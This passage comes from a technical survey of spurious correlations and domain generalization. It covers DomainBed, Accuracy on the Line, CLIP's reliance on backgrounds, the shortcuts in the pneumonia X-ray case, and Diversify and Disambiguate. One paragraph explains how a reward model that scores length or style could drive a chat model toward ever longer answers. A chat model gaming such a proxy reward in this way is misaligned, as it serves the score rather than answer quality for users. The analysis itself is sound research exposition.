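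Mitchell and colleagues don't need to name the spurious feature, because they assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task, so that the student's gradients mostly reveal shortcuts. When the student also uses the core feature, the penalty pushes the teacher away from that as well. The penalty also favours a teacher that uses the shortcut in reverse over one that ignores it. Suppose the student's gradient is 0.2 for the bird and 1 for the background. A teacher with gradient $(1, 0)$, which ignores the background, gets a penalty of 2.44. A teacher with gradient $(1, -1)$, which treats water as evidence against waterbirds, gets only 1.44. The classification term has to counteract this, so the balance $\lambda$ between the two terms matters a great deal. Mitchell and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy on validation data with labelled groups.

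They measured average and worst-group accuracy, and report the best results at the time on Waterbirds and CelebA and comparable results on Spawrious, a dataset of images of dog breeds on various backgrounds. They froze the earlier layers and trained only the last one, so "unlearning" here means that the last layer learns not to use the feature. The representation still contains the feature, as it does after the single-weight edit.

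### Separating style from content

*CLEAR* (Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard, 2025) changes the representation. It trains a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. It divides the code into a content part, which should hold whatever determines the label, and a style part, which should hold everything else. A classifier that uses only the content part should then be unaffected by changes in style.

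They shape both parts by comparing pairs of examples. For example $i$, let $\text{pos}_i$ be its total similarity to other examples of the same class and $\text{neg}_i$ its total similarity to examples of other classes. The two losses are

$$\ell_i^{\text{content}} = -\log\frac{\text{pos}_i}{\text{pos}_i + \text{neg}_i}, \qquad \ell_i^{\text{style}} = -\log\frac{\text{neg}_i}{\text{pos}_i + \text{neg}_i}.$$

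The content loss pulls members of the same class together. The style loss, which Sun and colleagues call anti-contrastive, swaps the roles of same-class and different-class pairs, which discourages style codes that reveal the class. The style loss is 2.30 if 90% of an example's style similarity is to its own class, and 0.69 if the similarity is split evenly between its own class and the others. Negating the content loss would have the same aim, but the negated loss has no lower limit and could overwhelm the rest of the training.

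CLEAR needs class labels but not style labels. On several image datasets, Sun and colleagues could swap the styles of two pictures while keeping their content, and classification improved on combinations of content and style not seen in training.

The style loss removes label information from the style part, but this does not necessarily remove style from the content part. The difference matters most when the correlation is strong. In Waterbirds, an accurate record of the background predicts the label 95% of the time, so the loss penalises storing it in the style part but not in the content part, where it helps to group the classes. The loss can therefore favour putting the spurious feature in the content part, where it should not be. Sun and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that style and label would be unrelated in a large unbiased dataset, but the network trains on a biased one.

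### Reversing what is specific to a domain

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) bring unlearning back to the setting with several training domains in *Unlearning During Training*. After each pass through the training data, their method, Identify and Unlearn, finds the examples and the parts of the network responsible for domain-specific learning and reverses some of that learning. It can be added to almost any other method.

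According to a secondary summary, Papernotes' *Unlearning During Training*, each round has three steps. The first estimates what would happen if a given example had not been in the training set. Examples that change the parameters a lot but hardly help on validation data become candidates for unlearning. The second looks at each channel, meaning one of the many feature maps inside the network, and computes

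$$\text{IDV}(c) = \operatorname{Var}_d\big(\sigma^2_{c,d}\big),$$

where $\sigma^2_{c,d}$ is the variance of channel $c$'s activation within domain $d$. A channel with variances of 4, 4 and 4 in photographs, cartoons and sketches scores zero, and one with variances of 1, 4 and 10 scores 14. The third step takes the candidate examples and the high-scoring channels and performs gradient ascent, which changes the parameters of those channels so as to raise the loss on those examples.

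Zhao and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks, combined with fifteen other methods, and report average gains in out-of-distribution accuracy of up to 3.0%. For ERM on PACS, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.7%, according to Papernotes. Reversing the candidate examples in every channel lowered accuracy to 78.9%, and reversing all examples in the selected channels lowered it to 76.7%. If those numbers are right, unlearning reduces accuracy when applied too broadly, and the benefit comes from restricting it to the candidate examples and the selected channels together.

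The developer has to know which domain each example came from but does not have to name a feature. The method identifies domain-specific channels using a score based only on how much a channel's variance differs between domains. In Colored MNIST, where red is equally common in both training domains, a channel that records only colour has the same variance in each and scores zero, so the method would leave it unchanged. The new styles in PACS and new locations in Terra Incognita, two of the seven benchmarks, are more likely to change a channel's variance.

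## The view that better general training is enough

Identify and Unlearn raised out-of-distribution accuracy by at most three points on average, and switching to a larger network can raise it more. Such comparisons have led some researchers to a fourth view, that developers who want a model to work in new domains should mostly improve ordinary training, with larger networks, broader data and careful tuning. These researchers accept that networks use backgrounds and other shortcuts, but doubt that targeting these features adds much. Their approach also requires the least knowledge, since developers don't need separate domains, group labels or a list of suspect features.

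### DomainBed

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021). Earlier papers on domain generalization had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so nobody could tell whether a gain came from the new method or from better tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, and ran ERM and 13 other methods on it under the same conditions.

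DomainBed contains seven image datasets, including PACS, Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST. Each domain in a dataset was hidden in turn, and networks were trained on the other domains and tested on the hidden one. Each method was tried with 20 random combinations of settings. The whole study was repeated three times with fresh random choices, for a total of 58,000 trained networks.

Someone still has to choose among the 20 combinations, which is hard without data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules. Training-domain validation picks the network that does best on held-back examples from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds back a whole training domain at a time. Test-domain validation uses examples from the hidden domain, which a real developer would not have. These are the average accuracies over the seven datasets, in per cent:

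| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across domains. Group DRO treats each domain as a group here, so it has less information than it does on Waterbirds.

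Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beats ERM by more than one point, although CORAL led by 1.8 points in their own results with leave-one-domain-out validation. None of the leads was statistically significant. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by almost four points. They suspected that, for networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet largely determines accuracy in new domains.

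A tie with ERM is likely on DomainBed, partly because most of the methods become ERM when their penalty is set to zero, so a search over settings can usually find a version about as good as ERM. The choice of datasets also makes a tie likely. In the first version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noted that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain affects how images relate to labels. The other six mostly test diversity shift.

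On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM depends on how networks are selected. IRM averages 52.0% against ERM's 51.5% with training-domain validation, and 67.7% against 57.8% with test-domain validation. Training-domain validation selects networks by their accuracy on held-back training examples, which have the same link between colour and label as the rest of the training data, so it favours networks that use colour. IRM did produce better networks, but a developer without test data would have had no reason to pick them.

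### Later comparisons

Many ImageNet photographs resemble DomainBed's test images, so a pretrained network may do well in a "new" domain because it has already learned from similar pictures. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training only the last layer of a pretrained network. On OfficeHome, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, accuracy was 67.9%, compared with 65.5% when they trained the whole network. On the sketches in PACS, which look much less like ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for the whole network.

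They then compared ten methods on networks pretrained without labels, which reduces the leak. ERM came sixth with a ResNet-50 and fifth with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. IRM was 0.2 points behind ERM in both cases. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over a stretch of training, came first both times, 3.3 and 2.0 points ahead of ERM. It doesn't compare domains or look for a spurious feature, so its success supports the case for better general training.

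*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several other findings that ERM is hard to beat, including that ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. The paper also points out that pooling the data and running ERM is provably not the best choice when $p(y \mid x)$ differs between domains. A model given an input's domain can then do better by adapting its prediction to that domain. IRM rules out this adaptation.

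*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives on smartphone sensor data instead of photographs. It found none that was significantly better than ERM overall, and several that were significantly worse in one of its two settings. ERM++ did best there, but its gain of 0.8 points was not significant.

The other comparison is less favourable to ERM than its summary suggests. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound and other signals, and called the gains of specialized methods over ERM marginal. The gain was marginal in sentiment analysis, where the best method beat ERM by one point. But in recognizing kitchen activities, the best method beat ERM by 4.3 to 5.6 points, depending on the signals used, and in diagnosing motor faults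 it reached 78.2%, against 69.9% for ERM.

These leads come partly from picking the best method after seeing the results. MBCD, one of the best methods on kitchen activities, came last on motor faults, so a developer who has to choose in advance can't count on the full gain. But a method that uses the gradient reversal of domain-adversarial training beat ERM's average accuracy by 0.5 to 4.1 points on every task with several training domains. Most of the other methods deal with how to combine sound and pictures, so their gains provide little evidence about spurious features.

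### Accuracy on the line

Benchmarks show that ERM is hard to beat, but not why ordinary accuracy should matter so much in new domains. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a pattern that would explain it. They measured the accuracy of more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, on the distribution each was trained on and on a shifted one.

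They plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical one. Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2, and so spreads out the accuracies near 100%. On this scale the points lie close to a straight line:

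$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + b.$$

The fit is often remarkably close. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Shifted data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 0.996 |
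| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

In the experiments on CIFAR-10, more data, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but not off it. Suppose $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$. Then a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy has 87.5% out-of-distribution accuracy, and raising the first to 99% raises the second to 94.8%. If every shift followed such a line, a developer could improve accuracy in a new domain without knowing anything about that domain. Miller and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and say it is unclear whether raising in-distribution accuracy is the only way, or even the best way, to improve out-of-distribution accuracy.

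They also give a simple model in which the line appears. Each input has $d$ dimensions, with average $y\mu$ and noise of size $\sigma$. In the new domain, $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, this gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

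Only the last term could move a classifier off the line. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so $\theta \cdot \Delta / \|\theta\|$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.003 with 100,000 dimensions.

The argument depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifier learned. Suppose instead that there are two features, the bird and the background, each with average $1.5y$ and noise of size 1. A classifier that uses only the bird is right 93.3% of the time, and one that weights both equally is right 98.3% of the time. If the background's link to the label reverses in the new domain, the first classifier still scores 93.3% but the second falls to 50%, so their ranking reverses. Miller and colleagues make the same point about a shift chosen by an adversary who knows the models. Researchers disagree about how often real shifts look like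 this, partly because the line may reflect how they build their benchmarks.

"Accuracy on the Line" reports exceptions to the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the correlation, giving an $R^2$ of 0.44. Giving the noise the same covariance as the pictures raised $R^2$ to 0.93, as the paper's theory predicts.

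### Broad pretraining and effective robustness

The line also provides a way to identify training that does more than raise ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the difference between its out-of-distribution accuracy and the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{out}} - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + b\big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from models trained only on in-distribution data. On the line with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$, a model that scores 95% in-distribution and 92% out-of-distribution has an effective robustness of 4.5 points.

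Pretraining on other data sometimes provides effective robustness. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images were more accurate both in and out of distribution, but stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies. On the wildlife camera images, pretrained networks followed a different line. Networks trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10 had closer to equal accuracy on CIFAR-10's old and new test sets. Fine-tuning seems to remove some of this advantage. Another study, which Miller and colleagues cite, found that models gain accuracy but lose effective robustness as fine-tuning proceeds.

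CLIP became the main example in the case for broad training data. It learns from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and does much better than networks trained on ImageNet when tested on variants of ImageNet. Supporters hope that such a large collection shows animals in so many settings that no single background is a reliable clue.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed comparison with an open version of CLIP on five datasets. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well CLIP matched each test image to its correct label, using the cosine similarity between the image and the text. They called an image well aligned if the similarity was above 0.21, and left out very low scores, which often meant a wrong label, and very high ones, which often meant that the label was written in the picture.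 These are average accuracies in per cent:

| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Fine-tuning CLIP with ERM made it six points worse. CLIPood, the best single method, beat ERM by 12.6 points, so the claim that nothing beats ERM does not hold for these networks. But CLIPood's gain comes from keeping the network close to its pretrained state, while CORAL, which matches features across domains, does no better than ERM. This is good evidence for preserving what a network learned from broad data, but it gives little support for removing differences between domains.

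Pretraining helps much less on images that it aligned poorly with their labels. On such wildlife pictures from Terra Incognita, the best combination of methods reached 24.9% accuracy, while a network also trained on the test location reached 83.2%. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones that carry over to other domains.

### Backgrounds in CLIP

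The ImageNet variants on which CLIP does well may also be the wrong test for it. Researchers designed them around the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet, and CLIP may have learned different shortcuts from its own data. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces CounterAnimal, a test set based on CLIP's own errors.

They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings, removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then measured one CLIP model's accuracy for each animal on each background, and kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than five percentage points. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the hard group. The dataset has 45 kinds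 of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

Other versions of CLIP also did worse on the hard group. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent, with the networks in order of size:

| Network | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
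| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

Increasing the training set from 400 million to two billion images barely reduced the drop. DataComp-1B has about half as many images as LAION-2B, but its developers selected them more carefully, and training on it led to a much smaller drop. Larger networks also had smaller drops, though part of that improvement would be expected of any more accurate model. Between the smallest and largest networks trained on LAION-2B, the raw drop almost halved, but the gap on the probit scale, which accounts for this expected improvement, shrank by only about a quarter, from 0.54 to 0.42.

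Networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on the hard group than CLIP did. But Wang, Lin and colleagues picked the animals and backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed, so this does not show that ImageNet networks are more robust in general. That CLIP model had the largest drop, at 30.2 points, and some of it must come from the selection. The comparison shows that a model can look robust on tests built around another model's shortcuts.

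Backgrounds may not cause the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with OCCAM, a procedure that uses masks to separate the object from its background. For two strong models, the gaps of about 10% and 6% hardly changed, so backgrounds cannot be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked groups of related pixels to see which parts of a picture affect the prediction. It attributes the errors more to unusual viewpoints, differences in scale and confusion between similar species than to backgrounds. A polar bear on grass may differ from one on snow in how far away it is and which way it faces, and natural photographs do not separate these factors.

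Other measurements from 2025 are more favorable to CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) collected over 220 ways in which CLIP gives high scores to the wrong pictures, and measured how well it separates these pictures from real members of the class. Spurious visual features affected CLIP less than they affected linear classifiers, and affected larger versions of CLIP even less. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with writing inside the picture. All of these results concern CLIP and its variants, except that Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two early chat models that accept images. Both are far behind the models that people use in late 2026.

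### Language models

Language models are a harder test of the idea that scale is enough, because they learn from even broader data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied whether spurious correlations cause hallucinations, which are false answers presented as fact. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer city. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the attribute linked to it. Otherwise the attribute was random.

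They trained models on texts about half of these people, then trained them to answer questions and to say "I don't know" about people who weren't in the texts. As $\rho$ rose, the models refused less often when asked about people who weren't in the texts, and recalled fewer facts about people who were. Methods for detecting hallucinations also got worse, both those that measured the model's uncertainty and those that used a probe on its internal representation.

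If $\rho$ is 0.9, guessing a stranger's birth city from the surname is right at least 90% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore encourages the guess, and does not push the model to be less confident in it than in a fact it has read. The developer wants the model to distinguish such guesses from facts it has read, which average accuracy does not measure.

Wang, Dong and colleagues describe these hallucinations as "immune to model scaling". They base this on a comparison of models with 100 million to one billion parameters, in which the larger models were no less affected by the correlation. That range is far too small to show whether the same is true of the largest current models.

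They also tested GPT-5 and three open-weight models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody knows the strength of each correlation in real training data, so they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The greater this overlap, the more confident the models were and the more consistently they repeated the same answer over ten tries, even when it was wrong. For the two smaller open models, most detection methods were barely better than chance at the highest overlap. The measure is loose, because names also appear together when the facts are connected, but the results show that this kind of confident error also occurs outside small models trained on invented people.

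Reward models, which score a chat model's answers so that further training can raise the scores, can have a similar problem. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the time because it is usually more complete. A reward model that measures only length would then score the preferred answer higher 70% of the time. Training a chat model to raise that score would make its answers longer and longer, and length would soon stop indicating quality. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this, because length would predict the winner just as well in the new data. Features of style, such as headings or a confident tone, can cause the same problem.

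### When one kind of robustness costs another

If robustness were a single quantity, any training that increased it would also help against spurious features. Adversarial training is a good test of this because it reliably improves one kind of robustness. It trains a network on inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, so that such changes cause fewer errors later.

Work from 2022 found that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study when this happens. They use a linear classifier with a core feature of average strength $\mu_1$, which always agrees with the label, and a spurious feature of strength $\mu_2$, which agrees with the label in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples. They fit a classifier, move every training example slightly in the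 direction that hurts this classifier most, and fit a second classifier to the moved examples. Then they compare the two classifiers on data with balanced groups.

The outcome depends on which norm limits the size of the change. An $\ell_\infty$ limit allows every input value to change by up to $\epsilon$, so the attack changes all of them by that amount. An $\ell_2$ limit applies to the total size of the change, so the attack mostly changes the features with the largest weights.

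A rough calculation shows why this matters. On average, the core feature contributes $\mu_1$ in the direction of the label and the spurious feature $(2\zeta - 1)\mu_2$. If each feature is a single number, an $\ell_\infty$ attack subtracts $\epsilon$ from both, so the spurious feature loses the larger share of its signal if

$$(2\zeta - 1)\,\mu_2 < \mu_1.$$

If the spurious feature agrees with the label in 70% of examples, the inequality holds as long as that feature is less than 2.5 times as strong as the core feature. At 95% agreement, the limit is about 1.11 times, as in Fazla and Hashemi's condition for which feature a network learns first.

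This matches what Wang, Pan and Wang report. With moderately biased data, $\ell_\infty$ attacks reduced reliance on the spurious feature over a wide range of strengths. With severely biased data, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, and could do harm if it was harder to separate.

The $\ell_2$ attacks did not consistently help and often did harm. The first classifier's weights are proportional to $\mu_1$ and $\tau\mu_2$, where $\tau$ is smaller than $2\zeta - 1$. The attack shifts each feature in proportion to its weight, so it removes a larger share of the core feature's signal than of the spurious feature's. This makes the spurious feature relatively more useful to the second classifier.

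Wang, Pan and Wang got similar results in simulations that recomputed the attack at every training step, as adversarial training normally does. But all the experiments use linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. In photographs, it is hard to measure how easily a network can separate the classes by the bird or by the background, so a developer could not easily predict whether adversarial training would weaken or strengthen the shortcut.

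## Which features count as spurious, and who decides

The people who built the Waterbirds dataset decided that the bird would be the core feature and the background would be spurious. Developers with ordinary data have to make that decision themselves, and the four views differ on which criteria they should use.

The statistical definition of a spurious correlation does not settle which features a developer should avoid. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other, so the link comes from chance or a third factor. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two correlate although neither affects the other. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and predicts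 the tides fairly well, so a developer who wanted only good predictions would have no reason to avoid it.

### Four meanings in use

Bell and Wang reviewed how machine-learning papers use the word. They searched the database Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers that had a free PDF and at least one citation. From a random sample of 200 they kept the 49 relevant ones, added 16 that these often cited, and worked out a list of meanings from the 65. They then applied the list to the other 513 papers, which yielded 222 more relevant ones. Only 12 of the 287 papers (4%) used the causal definition. The rest mostly relied on one or more of four others:

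| Meaning | A model should use only correlations that | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on data it has not seen | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

The percentages are rough because many papers never define "spurious", so the reviewers had to infer its meaning from the stated motivation. More importantly, all four meanings depend on something the data do not contain.

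A feature's relevance depends on the task. One ImageNet photograph labeled "tench" shows an angler holding up a fish, and the angler is irrelevant only because ImageNet has no label for anglers. Generalizability depends on where the model will be used, because no correlation holds in every distribution. Judging human-likeness requires an account of how people do the task, and some findings about visual perception differ between cultures. Human-likeness is also an odd standard for a medical system that is supposed to outperform doctors. Judging harmfulness requires someone to decide which harms count.

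### The X-ray classifier

The pneumonia detector that responded to a metal token is a good test of these meanings, though the usual account is slightly wrong. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

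AUC is the probability that a network scores a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans together had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Ranking the scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. This worked because Mount Sinai supplied about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases, while NIH supplied four in five of the other scans.

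The finding about the metal token comes from a different network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. This network was right on more than 99.9% of the scans from Mount Sinai and NIH, and heat maps showed that it responded strongly to the token, a marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Bell and Wang and the survey by Jiang and colleagues both attribute this response to the pneumonia detector instead. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

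The evidence that the pneumonia detector used the hospital to predict pneumonia is indirect but strong. Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but varied the rates at the two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and NIH. With 5% at each, AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same systems and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

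The hospital cue can count as spurious under all four meanings, but for different reasons. It is spurious by relevance, without any experiment, because the place where a scan was taken is not a sign of lung disease. It is spurious by generalizability because the detector did worse in Indiana, but it would not be if the detector were only ever used at Mount Sinai and NIH. It would still be of little use there, because a doctor at Mount Sinai has to rank Mount Sinai's own patients, and the AUC among those was 0.805. It is spurious by human-likeness because radiologists don't diagnose from markers, although doctors do take a patient's circumstances into account. Whether it is harmful depends on what happens to the patients whose pneumonia the detector misses.

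Zech and colleagues also discuss cues that separate the meanings more clearly. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so a detector might learn that portable scans are more likely to show pneumonia. That link may hold in nearly every hospital, so it meets the generalizability criterion but not the relevance one. A detector that relied on it could be accurate everywhere without giving doctors any new information.

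Doctors insert chest tubes to treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and many scans of the condition in the NIH data show one. The condition causes the treatment, so the correlation isn't spurious by the statistical definition. But a detector that relies on tubes will miss patients who arrive at an emergency department with an untreated collapsed lung, who most need the diagnosis.

### Why the training data cannot decide

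One might hope that a good enough algorithm could find the intended feature without being told the task in such detail. There is a simple proof that this is impossible in general. Suppose that every waterbird in the training data is over water and every landbird is over land. For picture $i$, let $c_i$ be the type of bird and $s_i$ the background, each coded as +1 or −1, so that $c_i = s_i = y_i$ throughout. One classifier outputs $c$ and another outputs $s$. For any loss $\ell$ and any weights $w_i$,

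$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(c_i, y_i) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell(s_i, y_i),$$

because the two sums are equal term by term. Reweighting the examples can't separate the classifiers, and neither can testing them on held-out pictures from the same source.

A better algorithm would not help. Suppose an ornithologist wants to sort pictures by bird and an ecologist wants to sort them by habitat, but they have identical training sets. An algorithm given only the training set has to treat them alike. For a picture of a duck in a forest, the ornithologist wants "waterbird" and the ecologist wants "landbird". If the classifier answers "waterbird" with probability $p$, it is wrong with probability $1-p$ for the ornithologist and $p$ for the ecologist. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them gets a wrong answer half the time or more.

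The proof holds only if bird and background agree in every example. A few counterexamples are enough to give the two classifiers different losses, but the classifier with the lower loss is then the one that uses the more predictive feature, which may not be the intended one. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does.

Whatever settles the choice must therefore come from outside the pooled pictures and labels. The four views differ in what they add:

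| View | What it adds | Which features it distrusts | If bird and background always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use what holds in every domain | A record of each example's domain | Those whose link to the label varies | Fails, because the link is the same in every domain |
| Balance the groups | Group labels, or guesses at them | Those the developer names, or that an early network relies on | Fails without new examples, because two groups are empty |
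| Remove the feature | A judgement about features inside the network | Those a judge calls irrelevant | Can work if the network has also learned the bird |
| Improve general training | Broader data and the preferences built into training | None in particular | Depends on what the network learned elsewhere |

The last row also involves a choice, though it may go unnoticed. Ordinary training returns one classifier, and because of simplicity bias, it is often the one that uses the background. In SHIFT, by contrast, a person explicitly decides which features to switch off.

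### Learning several answers and asking which is right

Instead of letting the training procedure choose, a developer can train several classifiers that fit the data equally well and choose between them afterwards. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method of this kind. They define the set of near-optimal classifiers as

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f : \mathcal{L}(f) \le \varepsilon\},$$

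where $\mathcal{L}(f)$ is the expected loss of classifier $f$ on the training distribution and $\varepsilon$ is small. Data from that distribution give almost no reason to prefer one member of the set to another.

Their method needs labelled training data and unlabelled pictures from the target domain. It trains one network with several heads, two by default, and minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

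The classification term makes every head fit the training labels. The middle term is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target pictures, which is zero if one head's prediction reveals nothing about the other's. The last term compares how often a head predicts each class with an expected frequency, to keep the head from giving all the target pictures the same label.

Lee and colleagues use mutual information because rewarding disagreement alone can produce two heads that depend on the same feature. If one head used the background and another always gave the opposite answer, they would disagree on every target picture. Their mutual information would be about 0.69, the maximum for two equally common classes. A head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background have zero mutual information if the target pictures show each kind of bird equally often on each background.

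The second stage chooses a head. The method finds the target pictures on which the heads disagree most, such as a duck in a forest, and a person labels them. The method then keeps the head that classifies the most of these pictures correctly. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, but in some experiments one was enough. Alternatively, a person can choose a head by looking at heat maps of what each one responds to, which requires no labels from the target domain.

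When the label and the spurious feature were perfectly correlated in training, the method did better with four target labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. On ordinary Waterbirds, it improved worst-group accuracy by more than 15% when no background labels were used for tuning.

Whoever labels the duck decides what the task is, so the ornithologist and the ecologist could start from the same two heads and pick different ones. But the method depends on how often birds and backgrounds match in the target pictures. If 95% of the target birds stand on their usual background, a perfect bird head and a perfect background head have a mutual information of 0.49, so the penalty pushes the heads away from the features the developer wants to compare. Waterbirds avoids this problem because its validation and test sets are balanced. The method also belongs to domain adaptation, because it needs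 pictures from the target domain, which a developer who knows nothing about that domain doesn't have.

### Testing causal features against all features

The discussion so far has covered how to identify spurious features, assuming that a model is better off without them. Some researchers doubt that assumption. Nastl and Hardt tested it in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had natural domains, such as different groups of patients.

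They sorted the features of each task with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The "arguably causal" features were the causal ones plus others that plausibly affect the target. Anti-causal features are effects of the target. For example, in predicting diabetes, education and former smoking were causal, and high blood pressure was anti-causal. Obesity was only arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also change weight.

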